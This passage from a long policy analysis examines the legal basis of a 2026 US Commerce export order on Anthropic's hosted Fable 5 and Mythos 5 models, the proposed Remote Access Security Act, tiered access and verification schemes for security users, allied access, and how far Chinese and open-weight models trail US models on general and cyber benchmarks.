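Lutnick therefore needed to act as quickly as section 744.22 allowed and as broadly as section 4817 allowed. A court might have let him combine the two, but he would have had to explain why section 744.22, a provision about military intelligence, justified a worldwide ban, or why a control under section 4817 could skip the process for identifying emerging technologies.

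He would also have needed to show that Anthropic was exporting something. Both provisions apply only to exports or transfers, but using a hosted model doesn't move its weights.

### Is using a model a "release" of technology?

The June letter covered "sending or taking" the models out of the country and also their "release" to foreign nationals. Commerce has never published its reasoning, but the argument it probably needs runs as follows:

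1. A model is "technology", which the export statute defines as information necessary for developing, producing or using some other item.
2. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person counts as an export, even inside the United States.
3. A user who questions a model draws some of that technology out of it. With enough questions, a rival can copy much of the model's ability through distillation.
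4. Letting a foreigner use the model is therefore a release.

Commerce clearly thought that using a model within the United States could be a deemed export. Lutnick's letter of 26 June, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), lifted the licence requirement for approved users "including deemed exports and reexports". He would not have needed to include deemed exports otherwise.

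Step 1 is contestable. Commerce had previously tried to control weights, but Mayer Brown thinks this would be the first time it had treated a model itself as controlled technology. The regulations include the word "models" in their definition of technology, but it has been there since at least 1996, long before today's AI. The definition also covers only information that is necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and Lutnick didn't name any such item for Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

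Most of the dispute concerns step 3. The Harvard Law Review essay cites a 2016 BIS rule against Commerce. Under that rule, a quick look at an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is merely possible access to technology that stays hidden. The engineer in Paris sends a question and sees only the answer. The essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release.

Commerce's best reply is distillation, since Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way. But that risk is not enough to justify the June order. Distillation takes an enormous number of questions, and one question about a page of code gives a rival almost nothing to copy. The risk might therefore justify requiring a licence for bulk use, or capping how many questions a customer can ask.

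Object code is a further difficulty for Commerce. The deemed-export rule doesn't cover this machine-readable form of a program, although a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that if the possibility of this laborious reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make providing access to a model one. Anthropic's position is arguably stronger than the comparison implies, because someone with the object code has the whole program, while a user of a hosted model has only its replies.

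This objection applies mainly to foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad can still be an export. For the engineer in Paris, Anthropic would rely on the simpler argument that it sent her no code of any kind.

The most damaging objection comes from BIS's own past advice. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, as long as the supplier transferred no technology or source code. Mayer Brown reports that companies across the industry have relied on these opinions, and that they were still on BIS's website when the June letter went out. An agency can change its position, but Commerce did so in a private letter to one company while the old advice was still public.

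Commerce could try to distinguish the earlier cases by pointing out that most cloud programs in 2014 returned the customer's own data in a more useful form, and that none could write a new exploit on request. That is a fair distinction, but a difference in what the model sends back doesn't show that the user has received the model.

Anthropic could also invoke the exception for published software in section 734.7 of the regulations, which excludes software that has been widely disseminated. The Harvard Law Review essay considers this a plausible argument, but it looks like the weakest of the objections. The public could use Fable 5 for three days, but nobody could download it or pass on a copy, and Mythos 5 went only to a small group. The argument is also in tension with the claim that users receive no technology. Lawyers can still plead both, by arguing that if access does transfer the model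 to users, Anthropic had already transferred Fable 5 to anyone who wanted it.

Under the present rules, ordinary hosted access is probably not an export, though opinion isn't unanimous. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's national security division, called the framework behind the order at least "facially plausible", but he too thought it "far from clear" that remote use of a model is an export. There is much less uncertainty about weights. A foreign employee who opens the weights file has probably received controlled technology, if a valid control covers the weights.

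### Controlling the answers instead

Rozenshtein suggested a way around the problem. If technology includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some equipment and software for cyberattacks are controlled items, then a model's answer that explains how to build or operate them may itself be controlled technology. Commerce wouldn't have to show that the user received the model, because the controlled technology would be the answer, which the user clearly received.

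Suppose the engineer in Paris asks for a correction to her own code, an explanation of a flaw already described on a public website, and a working exploit for a flaw nobody else has found. The correction is almost certainly uncontrolled. The explanation probably falls under the exclusion for published information. Only the exploit is a serious candidate for control, and a lawyer would still have to identify the controlled item it helps her develop or use.

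The Harvard Law Review essay counters that Lutnick's letter did not take this route. He named the two models rather than a category of answers, and he didn't identify the controlled items that the answers might help produce. BIS has also said that potential access is not a release, and a user has only potential access to an answer that nobody has yet requested.

Even if Lutnick had written the letter differently, the theory would be a weak basis for a complete ban, because nearly all of the model's answers are harmless. Rozenshtein recognised that Commerce would have to justify blocking the harmless answers as a precaution, on the ground that the model's safeguards couldn't reliably stop the dangerous ones. Whether they could is a question of fact, and according to Anthropic, the government's own testers later agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

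The wording is also a problem. Mayer Brown notes that the regulations use "required" where the statute uses "necessary". Either word seems too strict to cover an answer that only saves an attacker some time.

The theory is more convincing as a limit on what a provider may knowingly send. A company that delivered a working exploit to a Chinese intelligence officer would have a hard time arguing that it had only provided a cloud service. Ordinary customers would face output filters whose settings depend partly on export law. The theory could also affect companies that don't build frontier models. Mayer Brown warns that anyone selling AI-driven cloud products, especially tools that find software vulnerabilities, could face the same treatment if BIS extends its reasoning.

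### Twelve questions and a lawsuit without a ruling

The House letter came from two Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin. *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Liccardo's office, 2026) gives the deadline for a reply as 26 June. Lutnick partly relaxed the controls that same day.

The letter contains twelve questions. Besides asking about the legal authority and the missing process, the members requested the facts behind the military-intelligence finding and the technical tests that supported it. They asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether Commerce had judged them all by the same standard. They also asked when officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic, whether officials requested a voluntary pause, and whether they gave the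 company the facts and a chance to fix the problem. Other questions covered what would end the licence requirement, who would decide, and whether other developers had received similar letters or should expect them.

Kessler's testimony a month later left most of this unresolved. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this work belonged to another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He didn't say what the evaluation found.

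Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use it. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement. Legion argued that the government had exceeded its authority under both the export statute and IEEPA, and that the models and their outputs were protected informational materials.

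Legion dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, a lawyer at the firm, which represented Legion, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The dismissal leaves that question unanswered.

The timing suggests that similar cases could end the same way. Legion filed eleven days after the letter, and Commerce withdrew the controls seven days after that. A control that lasts a few weeks can cause damage and end before a judge rules on the merits. The developer also has strong reasons to negotiate, because the officials it would be suing can restore its product.

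A longer case can bring out the government's record, as Anthropic's separate legal dispute with the Pentagon shows. The government had to submit the administrative record behind its decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, and the judge wrote in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that "the record is slim". Nobody outside the government knows whether the record behind the June export order is more substantial.

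### The Remote Access Security Act

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a US House of Representatives bill, would settle part of the argument by letting BIS control "remote access" as well as exports, re-exports and transfers. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction, through a network connection, from somewhere other than the item's location. The definition applies only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

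The bill's text mentions neither chips nor AI models, but a model running in Virginia is very likely an "item", and the engineer in Paris would be using it over a network from another location. The same is true of a French student in Boston, because the bill requires the user to be in a different location from the item, but not in a different country. Commerce would no longer have to prove that either of them had received a release of technology.

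Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power now, because the House would hardly need to grant BIS a power it already had. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about an existing power, and a vote in one chamber doesn't change the meaning of an older statute.

The bill has moved very unevenly:

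- **7 April 2025:** A member introduced it in the House as H.R. 2683. Two days later the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 51 votes to 0, according to Open States.
- **17 December 2025:** Senator David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced a Senate version, S. 3519. WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act* shows it going to the Banking Committee the same day.
- **12 January 2026:** The House passed its bill by 369 votes to 22, a result recorded in The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee as well.
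- **August 2026:** The House bill was still there, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*.

The June order evidently didn't lead the Senate to pass the bill within two months. If neither version becomes law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill in the next one.

Passing the bill as written would fix the weakest part of Lutnick's legal case but not the procedure his critics dislike. "Could pose a serious risk" is a low standard, and the Secretary decides whether an item meets it. The bill sets no evidence requirement or time limit for that decision and creates no special appeal for a provider or its customers.

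The bill requires Commerce to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations on remote access, including the security risk and the likely effect on the economy. The committees can't veto the regulations. The requirement refers to "regulations", so Commerce might argue that it doesn't apply to a private letter to one company. This could matter because the bill adds remote access to one of the provisions that the House members had listed as a possible basis for the June letter. BIS would probably read that addition as permission to restrict hosted models by letter.

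Legal doubt is now one of the few restraints on a Secretary who wants to switch off a hosted model. Removing that doubt is sensible if Congress replaces it with a better restraint, but this bill mostly doesn't.

### What the November 2026 rule reaches

BIS's November rule stops Chinese companies from renting abroad the advanced chips that they can't buy. The phrase "remote access" in its title refers to this hardware, not to hosted models.

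Under the new section 744.24, the licence requirement depends on whether a data centre supplies "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' combined speed. Nvidia's H100, an older AI chip, rates roughly 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold.

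Operators can't avoid the licence requirement by spreading the work over several sites, because BIS counts data centres together if they share resources as one network. The requirement can also arise after delivery. If a data centre in Malaysia bought its chips for local customers and later rents a large block of them to a Chinese company, that change of use needs a licence. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

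None of this makes a licence necessary for the engineer in Paris. It doesn't appear to cover a Chinese company's subscription to a model in Virginia either, because the chips there have never left the United States. (American providers may refuse such customers for other reasons.)

One overlap is possible if an American developer serves its model from a data centre in Singapore and a Chinese company sends it so many requests that answering them takes more than the threshold amount of computing power. The data centre might then be providing that power "to or for" the Chinese company. The licence would still concern the chips, and a small model and a frontier model would be treated the same if they used the same amount of computing power.

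The rule's design is also modest evidence about the government's legal position. BIS issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed its writing, and they tied the licence to the physical movement or changed use of chips. They therefore did not have to claim that a remote user receives an export, which is the weakest step in the case against Anthropic. They may have chosen this design only because they found hardware easier to police.

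Congress is also still concentrating on chips. A senior House Republican released the annual defence bill on 8 December. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) that the bill would make Commerce require a licence for remote access to AI chips. Their article, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, mentions no provision on access to models.

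### What a licensing statute would have to specify

Days before the June letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model if third-party assessment finds unacceptable risks. Rozenshtein, who quotes the essay, notes that Amodei also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Rozenshtein agrees that Congress should write the framework, but deciding what goes in it is harder.

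The statute first has to define what makes a model dangerous enough to restrict. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, contrasts a test of added risk with a test of capability alone. He expects the capability test to cover far more models, because almost every frontier model can do something sensitive. But he also makes a serious case for it, arguing that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread and that a government that waits for proof of added risk may act too late. The capability test is also easier for officials to apply, so agencies will tend to move towards it unless the law stops them.

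Congress could use the tests for different decisions. A high score on a capability test would let officials demand access to the model and begin a review. To withhold the model from foreigners, officials would have to show that it adds risk in the form the buyer would receive. The statute should also allow for occasional safeguard failures because, as Reddie warns, a law that required perfect safeguards could rule out useful frontier models.

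The government already has a centre that tests models before release, but according to Hoefer, no published standard sets out which findings lead to which restrictions. A law could require officials to test the restricted model beside its closest rivals and give the developer the results, with classified details going only to staff who have clearance. The comparison would be the most useful guard against favouritism. If officials restrict only one of two companies' models that perform alike, they should have to explain why in writing. An independent assessor would make it harder to adjust the results to suit the decision.

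The June order lasted "until further notice", and Commerce kept the right to bring it back. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) objects that the settlement has no defined criteria for reimposing the licence requirement. A statute could let officials act immediately but make them justify a longer restriction. For example, Congress could allow an emergency order of 72 hours, an extension to 14 days if tests found added risk, and anything longer only after a full licensing decision. Under those rules, Lutnick could still have taken Fable 5 offline on the evening of 12 June, but to keep it offline he would have needed test results showing added risk by 15 June and a formal licensing decision by 26 June. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the order would have ended in its first week.

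These numbers are debatable. Three days may be too short to test a difficult jailbreak, and a company could stall until the deadline passed. The law could pause the countdown while a developer withholds access or information. Officials may also object to the whole idea. When a Republican member asked in July whether Congress should scrutinise BIS's policies instead of funding more enforcement, Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". But a deadline that begins after the model is offline slows the government very little.

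An appeal has to be decided within the same few weeks to be useful. Someone other than the official who signed the order should hear it, and a judge should be able to see the classified evidence. Congress would also have to decide whether customers can take part. According to Spencer Fane, Commerce imposed and lifted the June controls without notifying or consulting the businesses that had built on the models. Legion had to file a federal lawsuit to be heard. A statute could give customers notice and let them request a temporary exemption, so that a hospital or law firm could keep using a model while the government and the developer argue about who else should have it.

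## Choosing which foreign users keep access

The export order of 12 June restricted access for Anthropic's users by nationality. Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly lifted it for users whose employers were on a list. A French engineer at an American bank on the list could then use Mythos 5 again, but an American engineer at a French bank in Paris could not.

Tiered access always produces some odd cases like this. The number depends on what the permission applies to, how the provider checks users' identities, what conditions users must meet, and who can revoke access.

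### The approved list of 26 June

Lutnick attached the list to his letter as Annex A. Semafor reported that the 100 or more institutions on it included major companies and government agencies, but named none of them. A source quoted in the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) said many were Fortune 500 companies.

The exemption covered both exports and deemed exports, so a listed bank could apparently give Mythos 5 to a French employee in its Paris or New York office. In effect, Commerce vetted the employer and left the employer to vouch for its staff. This is sensible because a bank already knows who works for it and Anthropic doesn't.

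But the terms that Axios quotes mention employees, not contractors. Greenberg Traurig had warned after the June order that deemed exports can extend to contractors and affiliates, and to company systems that automatically send requests to a model. A listed company that had outsourced its security work to a foreign firm might therefore have had permission for its own employees but not for the contractors doing that work.

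Foreign organisations had to wait, although Anthropic had widened access to Mythos in early June to about 150 organisations in 15 countries. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* relays a Financial Times report that the countries included France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. Anthropic had chosen organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, in most cases affecting more than 100 million people. A foreign power company could meet that test as easily as an American one. The June list put American institutions first, which made vetting easier for Washington but had little to do with how much damage an attack on them would do.

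When the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic did not say when its international partners would regain access. It announced the next day that access to both models "is now restored", but did not say whether this included partners abroad. In August it was still expanding Project Glasswing with the US government. On 6 October it opened a much broader route to Mythos and began accepting applications from security professionals in general.

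### Nationality, country, organisation or use

An official can base access on a user's nationality, current country, employer or intended use. Any of these criteria will wrongly exclude some users and wrongly admit others.

| Permission attaches to | Example | Who is wrongly shut out | Who is wrongly let in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | The order of 12 June | A French researcher at Anthropic who could help repair the safeguards | An American working for a hostile client |
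| Country | The Diffusion Rule's eighteen favoured countries | A well-run hospital in any other country | A front company registered in Paris |
| Organisation | The list of 26 June | A volunteer who maintains software that banks rely on | A dishonest employee of a listed bank |
| Use | Anthropic's present scheme for security work | A defender whose tests look like an attack | An attacker who lies about whose system it is |

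Nationality is the worst criterion for deciding who may use a hosted model. It is hard to check, is a poor guide to a user's intentions, and makes no sense for automated requests. If a company's software sends requests on behalf of a team with several nationalities, it is unclear whose nationality should count.

A country rule is easier to publish, and allies can negotiate over it. But it would have missed the case that most annoyed US officials in the spring, the South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China. South Korea is a close ally, and the company was presumably who it claimed to be. Officials could check its connections only by looking at the company itself.

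Approving users by organisation allows that kind of check, but officials and providers will tend to approve large, familiar organisations first. Yet much of the software that large companies depend on comes from volunteers and small firms. A rule based on how the model is used can include those people, but the provider then has to monitor what they do.

The same choice comes up inside the laboratories, where Commerce first excluded and then readmitted Anthropic's foreign staff as a group. Khawam and Schnabel argue in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) for vetting staff according to risk, so that American laboratories can keep recruiting abroad. This would be slower than either blanket rule, but the extra work seems worthwhile for staff because someone with access to the weights file can do far more damage than a customer.

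The best arrangement for hosted models is probably to approve organisations, limit what each may do, and use an organisation's country mainly to decide how closely to check it. Anthropic's current scheme is fairly close to this.

### One model, sold in two versions

Tiers would be expensive if every tier needed its own model. Anthropic avoids this by changing only the safeguards, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At the June launch, the safeguards came into play in fewer than 5 per cent of Fable 5 sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). (That was before the stricter classifier that ended the June dispute.)

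The current pair dates from 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that they are again the same underlying model, at the same price. The terms in December are:

| | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone on a paid plan, and developers through the API | Approved users in cybersecurity or biomedical research |
| Price per million tokens | $8 for input, $40 for output | The same |
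| Security requests | Many go to Opus 4.8 instead | The model answers within limits set for the user's tier |
| Biology requests | Many go to Opus 5 instead | Separate approval for life-sciences work |
| Data | Anthropic keeps it for 30 days by default | Anthropic keeps it by default |

For most customers, such as a French insurer, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are nearly identical. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 75.3, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The difference is large only for customers whose work Fable's safeguards block. A French company that tests other companies' defences, for example, would lose much of what it was paying for if it had Fable instead of Mythos.

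OpenAI also sells restricted versions of its models for security work. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions GPT-5.5 Cyber and a "trusted access" scheme, and Anthropic's own comparisons now include a GPT-6 Cyber. During the June delay to GPT-5.6, OpenAI shared its early partners' details with the authorities. A delay like this affects every customer, including those who only want help with routine work such as spreadsheets, whereas offering versions with different safeguards mainly affects dangerous uses.

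Anthropic has also found a way to offer some of Mythos's abilities without offering the model. Since 21 August, business customers have been able to use Mythos 5 to scan their own code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but they cannot ask Mythos to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) reasons that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly. That seems right, and the scanning service would suit foreign customers whom nobody has had time to vet. Some risk remains, because a flaw in shared software is useful to an attacker even when it comes with a repair. Customers who need to test whether a flaw is exploitable would also still need the model.

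### How Anthropic checks its users

The scheme for security professionals is called the Cyber Verification Program. It has three tiers, which Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced in October and which all now include Mythos 5.2:

- **Defense Access** is for people who protect systems, for example by analysing malicious software or checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
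- **Red Team Access** is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks to find weaknesses. It allows up to 75 users and has a target of two weeks, though reviews are running late.
- **Specialized Access** is for the riskiest tests, on systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. It allows up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government and sets no target date.

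Access has changed a lot since June, when Washington was approving institutions by name. An individual researcher can now apply to Anthropic for a version of Mythos and may get an answer by the end of the week. The published terms list no nationality requirement. Applicants can use a passport or a national identity card, and the United States doesn't issue national identity cards, so Anthropic evidently expects foreign applicants.

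Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires an individual to show a government identity document, and they may also have to take a live photo of their face. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. A testing firm must also prove that it is established, for instance with an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm without such proof needs at least a year of registration, two certified testers and an example of recent work. These rules make it harder to set up a front company, but they also turn away good firms in their first year.

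Anthropic checks individual users within an organisation less thoroughly. The organisation's administrator can add colleagues without a new application, up to the tier's limit. For the two higher tiers, the organisation must attest that it has done background checks, and Anthropic relies on its word. An order restricting access by nationality, like the one in June, would therefore still be hard to carry out. Anthropic could quickly cut off Mythos customers registered abroad, but it would not necessarily know the citizenship of everyone on an approved American team. It would know even less about ordinary Fable users.

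Identity checks are also limited because they can confirm that a company exists and that an applicant works there, but can't predict what the applicant will do later.

### The conditions, and why foreigners may dislike them

Approved users must protect their accounts, because a thief who takes over a vetted account gets its permissions. For now, Defense Access requires users to complete a second login step and to replace their API keys (the passwords that programs use to reach a model) at least every seven days. From 15 December, it will require a login method that fake websites can't capture and will no longer allow long-lived keys. The higher tiers add rules about devices and network connections. If an organisation exceeds its user limit on Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces there lose the special access until it is back under the limit.

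Permission normally covers only an organisation's own systems. A security company needs further approval for each service it wants to provide to clients, and it can't yet offer any product that lets clients give Mythos instructions. These limits stop unapproved organisations from getting access through an approved company. But they favour large organisations with their own security teams over small hospitals and town councils that hire outside firms.

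Data retention is the condition most likely to trouble a foreign government. Anthropic keeps records of what users in the programme do, and by default its staff can review requests that its automatic checks flag. Without records, it would struggle to notice an approved user attacking someone else. But a French ministry's records would amount to a list of the weak points in its own computers, held by an American company. France moved its health data away from Microsoft because of a less serious risk.

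Anthropic exempts some customers and is developing a system that would keep the data in storage the customer controls while automatic checks continue. This system would meet much of the objection, but it was not yet generally available in December.

### Who decides, and who can change their mind

Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A refused applicant can try again after seven days, but the terms mention no appeal to anyone outside the company. The US government can also intervene, because Lutnick kept the power to reconsider the June settlement. A foreign customer can therefore follow every rule and still lose the model because of a dispute it has no part in.

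It is less clear how much the government decides from day to day. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report from 17 July that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could have the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the government now had to approve the customer lists for Project Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. The White House replied that participation was "voluntary".

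Both descriptions could be accurate in a narrow sense, because a company can volunteer for a scheme in which officials choose the customers. The list of 26 June is direct evidence that officials have done so at least once. At the time, Anthropic welcomed the "progress" and promised to keep working with the government, while OpenAI complained that the reviews of its own model were unsustainable. Benno Kass, a Commerce spokesman, told Semafor that the department had worked diligently for two weeks to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security".

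Anthropic's later documents suggest a more limited role for the government. In August the company described the expansion of Glasswing as a collaboration with the government, but since October the published terms have included joint review only for the top tier. If those terms are complete, the government helps to choose the few organisations that may practise attacking a power grid, and Anthropic chooses the rest. But the terms might be incomplete, because officials can ask a company by telephone to drop a customer, as they did with the South Korean one, and nobody outside would know.

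RUSI's essay asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what an excluded user can do about it. Anthropic has published detailed criteria for its lower tiers, but the government has published none. Without revealing anything secret, it could list its grounds for objecting to a customer and let the customer respond. A company might be able to remove a suspect investor, but only if someone tells it that the investor is the problem.

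### How the allies fared

Allied governments mostly learned where they stood from the June order, like everyone else. The State of AI reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the order before the G7 summit as a warning against relying too heavily on American technology. At the summit in Evian, France, President Macron met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and European leaders met President Trump and several AI companies. According to RUSI, they did not discuss the order and reached no firm result. Trump said afterwards that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, which helped the company more than the allies.

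When NATO leaders were preparing to meet in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, Fable 5 was available again, but Washington still controlled access to Mythos. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, relays a Politico report that this control gave Trump unusual leverage over the other members. European Union institutions had openly demanded access to Mythos, and only a few countries, including Britain, had initially been allowed to evaluate it. Even so, Stanciuc expected the subject to barely come up in the official summit business.

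Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, gave the best argument for giving allies access. She told Politico that every capability available to adversaries is also available to the alliance, provided that its members move first. NATO members run connected systems and share secrets, so an unrepaired flaw in one ministry can expose the others. American officials have an equally practical worry that each extra government with access is another one that spies can penetrate. That worry supports strict security conditions for allied defenders, but it doesn't really support denying them the model while their American counterparts use it.

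Allies also care about the order in which governments test a new model. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5 before its launch, but the 30-day review in the June executive order puts American agencies first, an arrangement that RUSI calls a "preview before the preview".

Suppose a developer has 45 days between finishing a model and releasing it. If American agencies test it alone for the first 30, British testers have only 15 days left, and they will probably find any serious problem too late for the developer to fix it carefully. If both start on the first day, they can compare results without necessarily delaying the release. The order doesn't clearly require the British to wait, because it leaves open whether an allied testing body counts as one of the "other trusted partners" who must.

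American officials may want to test the model first so that they can repair their own government's systems, or because some of their tests are secret. These are better reasons to withhold certain results than to keep British testers away from the model, since a second team with different methods may find what the first one missed.

In the European Union, by contrast, RUSI notes that published law lets the AI Office demand access to general-purpose models and evaluate them. However, developers are reluctant to volunteer access because the office also regulates them. The legal power to test a model doesn't guarantee that developers will willingly provide early access, and it doesn't give European defenders the right to use the model.

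### Will foreigners get an "export grade"?

Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that different countries will receive different versions of the same American AI. Close allies such as Britain, Japan and Australia would negotiate for better models and shorter delays, while other partners would get weaker versions and less warning before a withdrawal. The essay compares this with arms sales, where the United States has sometimes kept its most advanced equipment and sold allies slightly less capable versions. The provider of a hosted model can keep changing it while customers are using it, whereas a fighter aircraft is largely fixed once the buyer has it. A weaker grade of model would be easy to create, and foreign customers might find it hard to detect.

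The commercial objection to a weaker foreign version is that developers need foreign revenue, and customers who know they are getting an inferior product have good reason to try a competitor. RUSI points out that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, a family of Chinese open models. A separate foreign version would also inconvenience American customers. A company with offices in Boston and Paris wants its staff to share the same tools, and might use the weaker version everywhere to avoid running two.

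So far the commercial argument has mostly won. A customer in Paris can buy the same Fable 5.2 as one in Boston, and Americans who haven't passed the checks can't use Mythos 5.2 either. As of December, the published rules separate vetted users from unvetted ones, wherever they live. The essay describes a possible future more than the present.

Some signs of the system it predicts are visible. The June list restored access for American institutions first, and the government has a say in the top tier. On 30 November, Anthropic also began offering Mythos 5.2 to American public-sector security teams through a cloud service built for US government work (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). That is an ordinary way to serve a government customer, but it gives American agencies a dedicated route to the model.

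The commercial argument for foreign access is also much stronger for Fable than for Mythos. Anthropic would lose a great deal of money if foreigners couldn't buy its general model, and would strongly resist such a restriction. The market for a model that tests power grids is tiny by comparison, so the company could give up its foreign customers there, losing little revenue, to avoid a conflict with Washington. If an export grade does appear, it will probably apply first to the most capable models, because their foreign users bring in the least revenue.

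Unequal access might also mean that allies get the same software later. If American defenders get each new Mythos two months before allied ones, and a new version comes out every two months, the allies will always be a version behind. Chicago Policy Review calls on Washington to tell allies what determines the level of capability they receive, when it can restrict their access and how they are protected from a sudden withdrawal. Allies should also ask when they will receive each version, and keep their own record of when it reached American users and when it reached everyone else.

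## Testing whether withholding a model achieves its aim

Any scheme for choosing which foreigners keep a model is based on the assumption that withholding it from the others does some good. Withholding it helps only while the people Washington wants to stop can't get a similar capability elsewhere. But customers, researchers and defenders go without the model for as long as the restriction lasts, even after the restriction has stopped working.

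Whether withholding a model works depends partly on who the target is. A Chinese intelligence agency can probably use any Chinese model, published or not, while a criminal gang is limited to models it can download or rent. Sometimes the target already has a substitute when the model is withheld. By Anthropic's account, other models available in June could already do everything in Amazon's report, so on that evidence withholding Fable 5 did not deny attackers any capability.

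### How far behind the substitutes are

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

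Both figures come from an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together. A model gets more credit for doing well on a hard test, and researchers can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. The scores are not very precise. Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April, scores 151.6, with a plausible range of 148 to 159. GPT-5.5, a closed model released three days later, scores 158.2, with a range of 155 to 166.

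The US government's testing centre, CAISI, uses a similar method with its own choice of tests. On its scale, the odds that a model solves a given task grow with its score:

odds ratio = 10^(difference in points / 400).

A model 400 points ahead therefore has ten times the odds, and one 200 points ahead has about three times. To convert the gap into months, the testers look for an earlier American model with the same score as the current Chinese one. In the spring, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese company's June model roughly matched GPT-5.2, released the previous December, a lag of six months.

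A gap in percentage points can look small because the test is too easy. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford University's AI Index, puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, which suggests that China has nearly caught up. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent on postgraduate science questions and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 92.9, but when asked to rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Mythos Preview 80.1.

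### Hacking ability needs its own measurement

For a restriction like the one in June, a model's hacking ability matters more than its general ability. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

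AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out what an unfamiliar program does. It also ran simulated attacks on computer networks, including "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps and about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven in the simulated attack.

The simulations have no defenders trying to stop the model and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so success in them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-run bank. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the results probably understate their abilities slightly.

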